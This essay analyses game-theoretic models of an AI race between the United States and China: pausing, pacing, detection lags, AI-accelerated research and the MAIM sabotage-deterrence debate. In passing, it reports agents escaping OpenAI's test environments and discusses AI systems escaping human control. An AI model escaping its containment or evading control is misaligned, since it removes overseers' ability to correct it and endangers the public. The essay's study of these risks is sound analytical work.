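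If the frontrunner's lead is 0.2 and C is still 3, the frontrunner pauses whatever its rival does, and the rival races whatever the frontrunner does. In this outcome, called "subversion", the rival defects rather than the frontrunner. By racing, the rival raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. The frontrunner could restore its own chance to 88 percent by racing too, but the risk of catastrophe would then rise from about 6 percent to the full 15 percent, so it accepts the lower chance of winning. If C rose above 3.56, the rival would pause too, and mutual restraint would be the only stable outcome.

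Roussel and colleagues find that preemption dominates when the states are close together. With these numbers, the worst case is a small lead rather than an exact tie. At a lead of about 0.13, mutual racing is the only stable outcome for any C up to about 3.1. The rival is far enough behind to gamble, and the frontrunner races in response because its lead is small enough to lose. The United States and China could be near this point if the right measure is the gap between their models, which is some months. If the longer gap in chips matters more, subversion is the likelier problem.

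The frontrunner's restraint depends on how a pause is defined in the model. A state that pauses stays in the contest but develops with full safety, and if its rival pauses too, its chance of winning is unchanged. This is closer to pacing, which means developing only as fast as safety work advances, than to the moratorium the paper argues for. A real halt would hurt the frontrunner more than this kind of pause if its rival could catch up in the meantime. The states also choose only once, so the model leaves out the commitment problem, in which a party cannot bind itself to keep a deal after its power has grown.

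Pausing is easier for both states when the winner's advantage is smaller or uncertainty is greater. Doubling σ to 0.2 in the level race lowers the thresholds from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.76 and 2.16, because a sprint is then less likely to decide who wins. Progress in AI could therefore make restraint either easier or harder. It may raise C by making the danger look real, but it may also lower σ by convincing governments that superintelligence is possible and that they know how to build it.

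### Trust and the speed of news

In a real race, each side has time to watch the other. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each develop a technology until they decide to stop for good, and note that the firms could also represent states such as the United States and China. The firms start at the same level, and each earns more as its own technology advances and less as its rival's does. Development also risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and that risk disappears only when both have stopped.

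If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, the race ends no later than the point beyond which even a firm racing alone would rather stop. Either firm can therefore stop first, knowing that the other will see it and follow. This reasoning fails if a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, because the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. Racing until disaster can then become an equilibrium, although stopping together remains one too.

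Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. The outcome depends on how likely each thinks it is that the other is rational:

- With low trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- With medium trust, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop at once and another in which nobody ever stops.
- With high trust, stopping first becomes worth the risk. Two rational firms may still race forever, but the chance of it shrinks quickly as trust grows. If the odds that the rival is rational are twice the minimum for this zone, the chance is at most one in four.

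At some levels of trust, faster detection makes mutual restraint harder before it helps. Rational firms can stop racing in two ways. They can stop together at a known moment, without waiting for proof, or one can stop first and rely on the other to notice and follow. When detection is faster, a firm loses less by racing a little longer to check that its rival has really stopped. If both firms do this, neither stops, and the joint stop fails. Stopping first is still too risky at that speed, and becomes worthwhile only when detection is faster still.

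In one of the paper's examples, a race lasts on average one unit of time before disaster, and each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at only about 8 percent. If news that one firm has stopped takes more than about 2.3 units on average to reach the other, rational firms can still stop together. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below 0.56 units, stopping becomes possible again because the risk of stopping first is low enough for one firm to take it. This low level of trust is enough because a safe joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing on. The figures illustrate the mechanism but don't indicate how much trust Washington and Beijing would need.

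A firm in the model stops for good, so its rival only has to learn that it has stopped. A government that pauses can restart in secret, so inspectors have to look for a breach rather than a stop. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that their upper limit on the race no longer holds if firms can restart. But they note that each side could then threaten to resume racing if the other does, which could support stopping even earlier. For an agreement between states, their result suggests caution about moderate improvements in monitoring. If both governments had planned to stop on the same day, somewhat better monitoring could tempt each to wait for proof that the other had stopped.

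### The case that racing defeats itself

The usual argument for racing has two premises: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage, and that states are well-informed, rational actors that put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both for the sake of argument and conclude that these premises make racing a terrible idea.

If a rival shares these beliefs, it will see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence. It may steal the results to keep up, erasing the lead, or attack to stop the project. The United States could avoid this dilemma if its rivals had not understood what superintelligence means, but then it would have nobody to race against. It could also hide the project, but data centres that large are hard to conceal. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but that would require a race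 so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

Even if the project survives all this, losing control of a system able to defeat every army in the world would be as catastrophic for its builder as for anyone else. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but they argue that the first premise makes it more likely. Rivals could probably match gradual progress, so a decisive advantage would require a very rapid jump in ability, and methods of control would have to keep up with it. Even if they did, the few people in charge of the system could dominate their own country, although the project's advocates defend it as a way to protect democracy.

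They conclude that both states would prefer mutual restraint to a race, which makes the situation a trust game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion, partly by doubting the first premise. The two arguments are in some tension, because one attributes much of the danger to the decisive advantage and the other plays that advantage down. But they can be addressed to different officials, since those who believe in the decisive advantage have reason to fear the race and those who don't have less to gain from winning it.

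Neither paper offers much guidance to a state whose rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what such a state should do because they consider the case unrealistic. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to do so. That is a reasonable reply while the rival is undecided, but in a trust game, a state convinced that its rival is racing does better by racing too.

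### A state that doubts the danger

Katzke and Futerman also describe a state that sees the danger and builds superintelligence anyway. In their example, the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of the system, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. Because it considers a Chinese decisive advantage as bad as a loss of control, building is the safer choice.

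The example implies that such a state holds back only if it thinks its rival is less likely to build superintelligence than its own project is to end in disaster. A government that puts the risk of disaster at 10 percent must be more than 90 percent sure of its rival's restraint, and one that puts the risk at 1 percent must be more than 99 percent sure. Imperfect inspection might therefore satisfy a government that worries about disaster but not one that doubts the risk, which weakens the claim that verification need not be very good.

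The model of Roussel and colleagues understates the problem, because a single number determines both how risky racing is and how much speed it gains. A government that doubts the danger would expect the same speed at less risk. If it put the risk at 1 percent and left the gain in speed unchanged, it would pause alongside a pausing rival in the level race only if it considered catastrophe about 38 times as bad as a safe win is good. For most such governments the race would be a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance would not change their minds. One doubter is enough to prevent restraint on both sides. With a C of 3, a worried government in a level race would pause if its rival paused, but it would race against a doubter.

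A government confident that it can control superintelligence may still have a reason for restraint, because a rival that expects to be dominated might try to stop the project by force or sabotage. Other governments may think that superintelligence is a fantasy. They would see no reason to race for it, but also no benefit in banning it, and would judge any limit by how much it would harm their ordinary AI industry.

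### How leaders saw the danger in 2026

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, which would move the world towards restraint if nothing else changed. They cite the more than 30,000 signatures on a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, the declaration by 28 countries at Britain's Bletchley Park summit that November, and the government safety institutes that followed. Their paper appeared in May 2026, but none of this evidence is from that year, and much of it concerns researchers and the public. Not every government continued in the same direction. Rendall and colleagues report that mass dismissals in the US government in early 2025 removed most federal employees working on AI, including on its safety.

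The clearest statements from 2026 came from company executives. In January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh, who quote both men, take these answers as a sign that each company would slow down only if its rivals did, as in a trust game. But an executive risks little by endorsing a pause he does not expect to happen, and neither man decides what a government will sign.

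The evidence that governments are worried about advanced AI is mixed. Andy Burnham and the 22 leaders and ministers who signed September's call for control of frontier models were plainly worried, and Xi Jinping said in November that AI must always remain under human control. In October, however, Rendall and colleagues wrote that policymakers would probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that the Trump administration had shown little concern about whether it would be properly aligned, meaning that it would pursue the goals its designers intended. A month later, Trump accepted the idea of minimum guardrails but rejected strong regulation.

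More leaders were talking about the danger by the end of 2026, but that does not show that the American or Chinese leadership feared it more than before. The models also depend on how bad a leader thinks losing control would be compared with losing the race, and speeches rarely reveal that. A government giving up part of its lead because of the danger would be better evidence, but none of the understandings between Washington and Beijing required either of them to do that.

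Greater fear might not produce restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, a more dangerous technology always shortens the race, because stopping removes the danger. They also consider a technology that stays dangerous after everyone has stopped, as AI might if systems already in use could still escape control. In that case, firms that face a high risk of disaster whether or not they stop have less of a future to protect, so they race for longer. However high the risk already is, stopping becomes attractive only if each further advance would add enough to it.

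## How being ahead changes the incentive to defect

A state that is ahead in AI could gain money, safety or lasting power over its rival by breaking an agreement. The rival can retaliate if the state has only become richer or safer, but perhaps not if the state already dominates it.

### What a lead is worth

Profit is the most ordinary reason to want a lead. A company with a better model wins customers, and a company that slows down loses some of its customers to competitors that don't. These losses are reversible, because a company that discovers a rival cheating can speed up again and compete for the same customers.

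A lead also gives a state some security, because it may still be ahead when it finds out that the other side has cheated. But a state that relies on its lead will dislike any agreement that lets the rival catch up, even if the rival keeps every promise. Rendall and colleagues note that analysts since Thucydides have seen uneven growth, and the shifts in power it produces, as a cause of war.

A decisive advantage would be worth far more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom in defining it as a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. The usual argument that AGI would provide this lead is that it could do most human work, which would bring economic and technological superiority, then military superiority. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that only a prize like this makes AI development a race, because a race needs a finishing line.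 Countries compete over economic growth, for example, but none wins permanently. If the winner lacked a decisive advantage, the losers could still resist it together and might eventually catch up.

Some American officials take the potential gains from AGI seriously. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire it.

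### Why retaliation fails against a final defection

The threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states choose each year whether to pause or race. Each gets 3 if both pause and 2 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4. Under a grim trigger strategy, each state pauses until either one races, then races every year after that. A state that cheats gains 1 that year and loses 1 in every later year. If it values next year's payoff at δ times this year's, cheating brings no net gain as long as δ is at least one half.

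Now suppose a year of racing alone has a probability p of giving the cheater a decisive advantage. A cheater that gains this advantage collects 4 every year from then on, because the other side can no longer punish it. A state will therefore hold back only if δ(1 − p) is at least one half (author's own calculation). Even a state that cares about the future as much as the present will cheat if p is above one half. If the advantage were worth 10 a year instead of 4, that same state would cheat if p were above one in eight.

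Patience usually helps cooperation, because a patient state cares more about being punished later. But when defecting can bring a permanent win, a patient state also values that win more.

The frontrunner is probably more tempted to defect, since it needs less further progress to gain a decisive lead. A year of secret racing might give the United States such a lead but only narrow the gap for China. The same threat of retaliation would then deter China more than the United States.

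The threat of retaliation can stop deterring defection even before a decisive advantage is within reach. If both states know the last year in which they can punish a breach, both will race in that year. Neither can then deter a breach the year before by threatening to race, because the other expects a race anyway. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the present. This argument fails if neither state knows when the last year will come. It also fails in a trust game, where mutual restraint can last even in the final year, so a state still has something to lose by cheating earlier.

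### How much AI speeds up AI research

How soon a lead could become decisive depends partly on how much AI speeds up its own development. The most direct evidence comes from a study of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the study between August and October 2026. The team examined performance data for released and unreleased models, reviewed computing and staffing records, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The news agency AP (2026) also reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as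 fast as a year earlier.

The doubling is uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. A rival government would have even less evidence.

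Doubling the pace of overall AI progress requires a much larger boost to researchers' labour, as Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's ability depends on its training compute and the efficiency of the methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour must increase by the square of that figure, or roughly four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra puts the boost needed today at perhaps ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a similar boost of about twelve times, but Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and people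 often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

Other measures give a more mixed picture:

- In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its usage figures, partly because compute is limited.
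- The research group Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In the second quarter of 2026, 8 percent of their working days produced code that would have taken an experienced engineer more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch treats this as an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built differently.
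- A METR note from August, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), looked at public records of progress on seven problems, including chess programs and the training of small language models. It found no clear acceleration.

The public records and METR's study of Anthropic do not necessarily conflict. The note appeared before the study had finished, and a company may keep its best methods to itself. The abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure as they improve, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

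The METR study sharply changed some forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had earlier drawn on a wide range of estimates. In August, it described one forecaster's central estimate that AI doubled the speed of coding, with a lower bound of 1.04 times. Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded from METR's figures that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive forecast by the paper's forecasters had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large effect by November. They all now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027.

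Anthropic has its own threshold for this kind of acceleration. Under the policy Cotra describes, a model crosses it when progress reaches, or is about to reach, twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI doing AI research is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, whereas Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. If a company and evaluators with unusual access can disagree about whether the company has crossed its own threshold, two hostile governments would find it even harder to agree.

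### What a lead of months can buy

When progress runs at twice the old pace, a six-month lead represents as much progress as a one-year lead used to. The lead can also grow if the leader's better models let it work faster than its rival. If the leader works at twice the old pace and its rival at one and a half times, the leader gains another six months of old-pace progress every year. If the difference in speed also widens, a short lead could become very large.

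It is much less clear whether the United States has such a lead over China. METR studied one American company, so we can't tell from its results how fast Chinese developers are improving. Secrets may also leak. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trains an AI that can replace its best researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model's weights. China would still be short of chips, but a stolen recipe could save it years of research.

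A technological lead must also become a usable military lead before it is decisive. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. An AI might design a better missile defence in a week, but a country would still have to build and install it. Fearon expects countermeasures, which could defeat some of the new weapons, and Rendall and colleagues note that AGI might even make nuclear forces easier to protect in some respects.

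These are good reasons to doubt that a lead of months would be decisive against a nuclear power. They give less reason to expect restraint, because a government may defect in the hope of a decisive advantage even if it would never have achieved one.

### A race with a safe speed

Leaders often have less dramatic reasons to keep going. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh ask when competing firms will hold back purely for profit. The paper followed Dario Amodei's call in September 2026 to "pace the frontier", which several other heads of American AI companies soon supported. The two economists had assumed in *Racing to Ruin* that stopping was final, but in the new paper two firms can slow down, pause and restart whenever they like.

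The model has four main parts:

- **Capability.** At every moment each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total progress it has made.
- **The safety threshold.** This is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with. It rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.
- **The hazard.** This is the rate at which disaster arrives. It is zero while the leading firm is at or below the safety threshold, and positive above it, where it may grow with distance. Disaster ends both firms' profits permanently.
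- **Payoffs.** A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profit at a rate of e^(αA − βB). Its own progress raises profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both earn more if they advance together. Each discounts future profits at rate r.

The hazard depends only on the firm that is furthest ahead, so a follower that pauses makes nobody safer. If the leader pauses when its models are already above the threshold, they remain dangerous until safety catches up.

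Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it draws level, while the leader may race for a time but then waits for safety or its rival to catch up. Once level, the firms race if they are below the threshold, advance at speed g if they are on it, pause if they are a little above it, and race if they are too far above it.

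### Two cutoffs and three regions

The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant level of danger that would give a race starting at the threshold the same value as it has under the actual hazard. The actual hazard may rise as the race continues.

If both firms pace along the threshold forever, each gets 1/(r − g(α − β)) per unit of initial profit. If both race, each gets 1/(r − (α − β) + λ), where λ is the effective hazard. Racing makes profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but it adds the hazard λ. Mutual pacing is therefore at least as good as mutual racing when λ is at least the lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β).

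The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, applies when a rival will race whatever happens. The rival's progress hurts a leader on the threshold whether or not the leader slows down, so a leader that slows to speed g gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth. If the hazard is greater than that, the leader gains by slowing down for a while, even if it does so alone.

In Fudenberg and Koh's worked example, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is 1/2, which gives cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.

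| Effective hazard | In the example | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing in all circumstances is not |

These results assume that firms respond only to their current positions, not to past conduct. If they can respond to past conduct, a grim trigger, under which both firms race permanently once either one races, can also sustain pacing in the middle region when the firms start level. The threat is credible because each firm does best by racing if the other races.

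The width of the middle region is (1 − g)β, so it depends on how much a rival's progress hurts. If β rises from 1 to 1.9, which is closer to how rival states may see each other, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.05 while the upper cutoff stays at 1. The lower cutoff falls because a race is worth little danger when each side's gains almost cancel the other's. Intense rivalry therefore makes mutual restraint worthwhile at much lower levels of danger, but it doesn't make the race any less stable.

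Faster safety research favours pacing because firms gain less by outrunning it. Greater patience also favours pacing if the hazard rises during a race, because patient firms give more weight to later dangers. Faster AI research makes pacing harder to sustain. The paper fixes the top speed at 1. If AI doubled both this speed and the speed of safety research, the cutoffs would double to 1 and 2 (author's own extension of the model). A hazard of 0.9, which could sustain pacing before, would no longer be enough. If safety research did not speed up, the cutoffs would be 1.5 and 3. The hazard might also rise, which would offset some or all of this effect. But an acceleration like the one METR reports could undermine pacing even if safety research sped up equally.

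### What restraint costs the leader

The worked example has an effective hazard of 0.9, which is in the middle region. The leader starts on the safety threshold with a capability of 0.2, and the follower starts with 0.1. If the leader slows to the speed of safety research and the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time.

Whether the leader gains by slowing down depends on what the follower does next. If the follower keeps racing and the leader has to start racing again, the leader ends up with 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit. It would have had 0.3448 if it had raced from the start, so it does better to keep racing against such a rival. If the follower paces once it has caught up, the leader gets about 0.370 (author's own calculation), so slowing down is more profitable.

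The leader would do even better, with 0.4, if both firms paced from the start and it kept its lead. But until the follower reaches the threshold, it can develop at full speed without adding to the danger, so it has no reason to stay behind. The follower also has a reason to hurry, because the longer it takes to catch up, the less the leader gains by waiting.

The leader therefore has to give up its lead to get lasting restraint, and a larger lead makes that harder. The table shows how confident a leader on the threshold must be that the follower will pace after catching up. The figures are the author's own calculation and use the worked example's values, but with a constant hazard of 0.9.

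| Leader's lead | Confidence needed before slowing down |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17 percent |
| 0.2 | 48 percent |
| 0.25 | 73 percent |
| More than about 0.29 | No level is enough |

When the lead exceeds 0.29, the follower takes so long to catch up that the leader prefers to keep racing, even if it is certain that the follower would pace afterwards. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, where a mutual pause preserves the frontrunner's chance of winning, a large lead instead makes the frontrunner more willing to pause. For the United States, a limit that preserved its lead would be a very different proposal from one that let China catch up, even if both made AI equally safe.

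Restraint can also come too late. When safety research is far behind, a pause means giving up growth for a long time while existing models remain dangerous, so the leader keeps racing. With the same constant hazard, two firms level with each other would wait for safety only if they were within about 0.06 of the threshold, a distance that takes an eighth of a unit of time to cover (author's own calculation). This range would be wider if the danger were low just above the threshold and grew gradually. But firms that prefer pacing at the threshold can still prefer racing once they have gone too far beyond it.

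### How long cheating can stay hidden

Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide their progress by keeping each new model internal for a fixed period L before the rival sees it. Both firms start out pacing, and each will race forever if it discovers that the other has cheated. By then, the cheater has spent L units of time at full speed and built a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps.

If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the detection lag is. If the hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, because racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile even in secret. Between the cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. This result requires the hazard to have a ceiling below the upper cutoff.

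To find the longest tolerable lag, Fudenberg and Koh compare the value of pacing, P(0), with the value of cheating, B(L):

B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(r − α + βg)s − Λ(s)) ds + e^(β(1 − g)L) ∫ from L to ∞ of e^(−(r − α + β)s − Λ(s)) ds

The first part is what the cheater earns while its rival is still pacing. The second is what it earns after its rival finds out and starts to race, including the benefit of the lead. Λ(s) is the danger that has built up after s units of time. Both values leave out the profits earned before the first hidden model comes out, since cheating cannot change them.

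The paper gives no numerical example of a tolerable lag. The hazard in its worked example has no ceiling, so the following calculation, which is the author's own, uses a constant hazard of 0.9 and keeps the other values. Pacing is worth P(0) = 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4, and the formula for cheating becomes:

B(L) = 1/2.4 − (1/2.4 − 1/2.9) × e^(−2.4L)

If the rival detects cheating immediately, cheating is worth 0.345, which is less than the 0.4 a firm gets from pacing. If the rival never detects it, cheating is worth 0.417. The two options are equal, B(L) = 0.4, when the detection lag L is about 0.61 units of time. If detection takes longer than that, each firm does better by cheating, and pacing collapses.

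The model's unit of time has no fixed length, so 0.61 units cannot be converted into months. It is a little over half the average time a race would last before disaster, which is 1.1 units at this hazard. The limit also changes quickly with the hazard, as the same calculation shows for other values.

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives | Cheater's lead on discovery |
|---|---|---|
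| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1 or more | No limit | Does not apply |

Detection has to be about three times as fast at a hazard of 0.7 as at 0.9. Deterring a government from defecting therefore takes much faster detection if it doubts the danger than if it fears it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten the detection lag, though governments would have to accept what the inspections reveal.

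Under these payoffs, no lead is decisive, because profits rise smoothly with the lead and the victim can always respond by racing. If a lead of 0.1 were enough to end the contest, a cheater would reach it after 0.2 units of time, and a detection lag of 0.61 would be far too long. Detection would have to come within the breakout time, the time a cheater needs to turn a breach into an irreversible advantage.

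The paper also appears to understate how useful hidden models are, because it assumes they bring neither profit nor danger until they are released. In reports Cotra cites, staff said that internal models were already speeding up their work. A cheater could use a hidden model to build the next one faster, so its lead would grow by more than the formula allows. Internal models can also be dangerous before release, as the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environments showed.

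### From firms to states

Fudenberg and Koh modeled firms and suggest only that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Some differences between firms and states would make restraint easier for states. In the model, disaster costs a firm only its future profits, whereas a government should also care about the citizens who would be harmed. If it does, it will accept less danger than a firm would.

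Other differences make restraint harder. The safety threshold rises at the same speed whether or not the firms pause, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a common argument that safety researchers need more capable systems, both to study and to help with their work. If that is right, a pause would also slow safety research, and the firms would have to wait longer for it to catch up.

A pause may also be less complete than the model assumes. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the training and experiments OpenAI tracked, the computing power used for models of that class fell by 59 percent in a week, but work on other models offset about 85 percent of the decline. The restrictions did limit the most sensitive work, though a rival counting only the chips in use would have seen little change.

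With only two players, nobody else can overtake them while they wait. But if Washington and Beijing both slowed AI development, a company or government outside the agreement could continue, and the leader would have to worry about more than one pursuer.

The model also leaves out sabotage. In the model, a firm that discovers cheating can respond only by racing, which does little good if the firm is already too far behind. A state could instead try to disable the leader's data centres, and might do so before the leader gained a decisive advantage.

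## Sabotage as a deterrent: mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued that the threat of such attacks could keep any state from trying to win the race to superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. The paper called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, a state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. If every state expects this, none makes the bid and nobody has to attack.

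### The proposal

MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation, as Delaney points out in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. The prediction is that great powers will use or threaten force to stop a rival from racing to artificial superintelligence (ASI). The recommendation is that they make this standoff more stable and develop AI slowly under its protection.

The 2025 paper presented MAIM as already the default. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed promoting the idea, more cautiously expects that it "will become the default regime". The cautious version fits the public evidence better. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development, asks in *Refining MAIM* (2025) why, apart from export controls, we don't already see states threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects.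 Covert sabotage would be hard for outsiders to see, but a threat can deter a state only if that state knows about it.

The proposed attacks form an escalation ladder, from covert interference to open cyberattacks, physical attacks and then wider hostilities. A state that starts with the milder measures gives its rival a chance to back down and finds out whether those measures work.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answered their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), which lists several measures meant to keep the standoff stable. Governments would discuss which projects they consider intolerable, make the escalation ladder clear in advance and let each other verify what their data centres are doing. They would also avoid fortifying AI projects in ways that a rival could take for a drastic escalation. The original paper recommended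 building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. States would therefore have to deliberately leave their most valuable projects partly exposed.

The argument has five premises:

1. Rivals see a bid for superintelligence as a threat to their survival.
2. They can detect the bid in time.
3. They can disable the project.
4. They would rather attack it than risk losing the race.
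5. The developer knows all this and holds back.

Deterrence works only if all five conditions hold. If each were 80 percent likely, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all five hold would be about one third (author's own calculation).

### Stopping a project instead of avenging it

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after a surprise attack. MAD deters by the threat of punishment for striking first, whereas MAIM deters mainly by denial, because a state that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect it to fail.

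*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the nuclear case as a formula. A first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the adversary's weapons before it can fire them, D is the damage the attacker suffers if the strike fails, and I is the upfront cost. If I is 1 and D is 100, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worth launching only if the prize exceeds about 12. With a 10% chance, the prize must exceed 910 (author's own calculation). Missiles that can survive an attack deter a first strike by keeping π small.

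The same paper argues that a race to AGI has no equivalent of this second strike. A leader that gets AGI and can control it dominates the follower completely, so the follower cannot retaliate. MAIM addresses this by moving the follower's attack earlier, before the leader is dominant.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that this kind of deterrence can work. They name seven features that made MAD effective and think MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line, visible attacks, attackers that the victim can identify, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure whether it has the other three, which are retaliation that survives a first strike, retaliation that succeeds, and weapons that stay under their owner's control.

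Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this holds MAIM to the wrong standard. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which was meant to stop a project, not to avenge an attack. They argue that the prospect of sabotage can deter a government even if it would never find out who was responsible. That answers part of the objection about attribution. But they also want early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far, and the rival won't know whom to negotiate with if the warning is anonymous.

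Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, has a deeper objection to the comparison with MAD. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that deterrence kept the peace in the Cold War because neither side could get away with a first strike, whereas MAIM would require both sides to be permanently ready to launch one. He had already criticised the idea with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, which warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

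### A threat to survival

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a government might risk war over another state's AI project because a state with sole access to superintelligence could invent and field new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. They write that an American promise to use such a system peacefully would not reassure Russia. A rival might also fear that the developer would lose control of the system. Even an ally could share that fear, since it doesn't depend on the developer's intentions.

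Critics doubt that one state would get so far ahead. Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal an American model. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of months could become enormous during fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, which they call an intelligence recursion. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed makes this reply more plausible than in 2025, although people still direct Anthropic's research.

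Even a state with a very large lead in AI might not be able to overcome a rival's nuclear weapons. James Fearon makes this case in a volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to get many things right at once, in a one-time operation it could never test. AI could improve simulations of the attack, but nobody would know whether their forecasts were accurate. The defender could move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb if missile defences became very good. Fearon concludes that the first state to build AGI would gain only limited leverage over a state such as China, and that the prospect does not justify a preemptive attack.

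If Fearon is right, a government that sabotaged a rival's project would take a great risk to prevent something that was not going to happen. It might do so anyway. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' volume, Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. A leader who believes that a rival is about to neutralise his nuclear forces has a motive to attack even if the belief is false.

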